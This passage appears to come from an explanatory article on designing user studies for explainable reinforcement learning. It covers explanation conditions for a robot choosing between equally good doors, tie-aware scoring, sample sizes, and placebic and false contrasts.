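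Researchers first have to establish the right answers with rollouts and drop any situation where the rollouts don't settle the answer. They then randomly divide participants into four groups. One gets no explanations, one gets the usual contrast with percentages, one gets explanations that mention ties, and one gets placebic explanations such as "I went right because I want to reach the table." Everyone watches the same runs, but half of each group should see the building and the robot's moves mirrored, so that a general preference for left or right can't affect the result.

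After this training, participants see new situations without explanations and answer three questions about each:

1. How likely is the robot to take each action next?
2. If it took the other action, would it still reach the table?
3. For this robot, is one action better, are they equally good, or can't you tell?

Participants answer the first question in percentages because the robot may break ties at random. In that case, the best possible answer is 50% for each door, and a participant who had to name one door would be wrong half the time. If the robot always goes right, however, people can learn its habit and predict every move while believing that the left door leads to failure, a mistake that the second question detects.

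*CausalXRL* (2026) shows why prediction alone isn't enough to test an explanation. Its participants chose among eight plans that an agent in a strategy game might follow when the enemy starts building heavy units. If two plans would work equally well, a participant who understands the game can still predict the wrong one. The groups also differed in more than the explanation, because the control group could look back at earlier states and the group given causal models could not.

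Scores on the third question have to take real differences into account, or people could get full marks on ties by calling everything a tie. A simple solution is to subtract the share of real differences that a participant calls ties from the share of ties that they recognise. With 12 situations of each kind, this gives:

| Participant | Ties recognised | Real differences called ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
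| Believes there is always a better action | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| Calls everything a tie | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| Can usually tell them apart | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 67 points |

A decision task is also useful. For example, a study could tell participants that a colleague needs the right-hand route kept clear for an hour, and ask whether they would send the robot left. Participants who know that the doors are equally good will agree, but those who have concluded that left is six points worse may refuse, even though going left loses nothing.

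If each person answered one question about a tie, detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 80% would take about 80 people per group. Asking each person more questions reduces this number, but not proportionally, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a design that needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. Its 29 participants predicted an agent's next move first without an explanation and then with one. People may do better the second time because they have thought for longer, but a placebic explanation would show how much of the improvement comes from that.

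The same study asked participants whether each explanation contained false statements. In a test with ties, researchers could include a few false contrasts (the Nao robot's answer may have been one) and count how many participants notice them. The researchers should tell participants about the false contrasts afterwards.

Researchers should set the rules for excluding participants in advance and apply the same rules to every group. They can ask about satisfaction at the end and report those results separately. Confidence is more useful to record with each answer, since a person who is sure the other door would have failed is more likely to act on that belief than one who is guessing.
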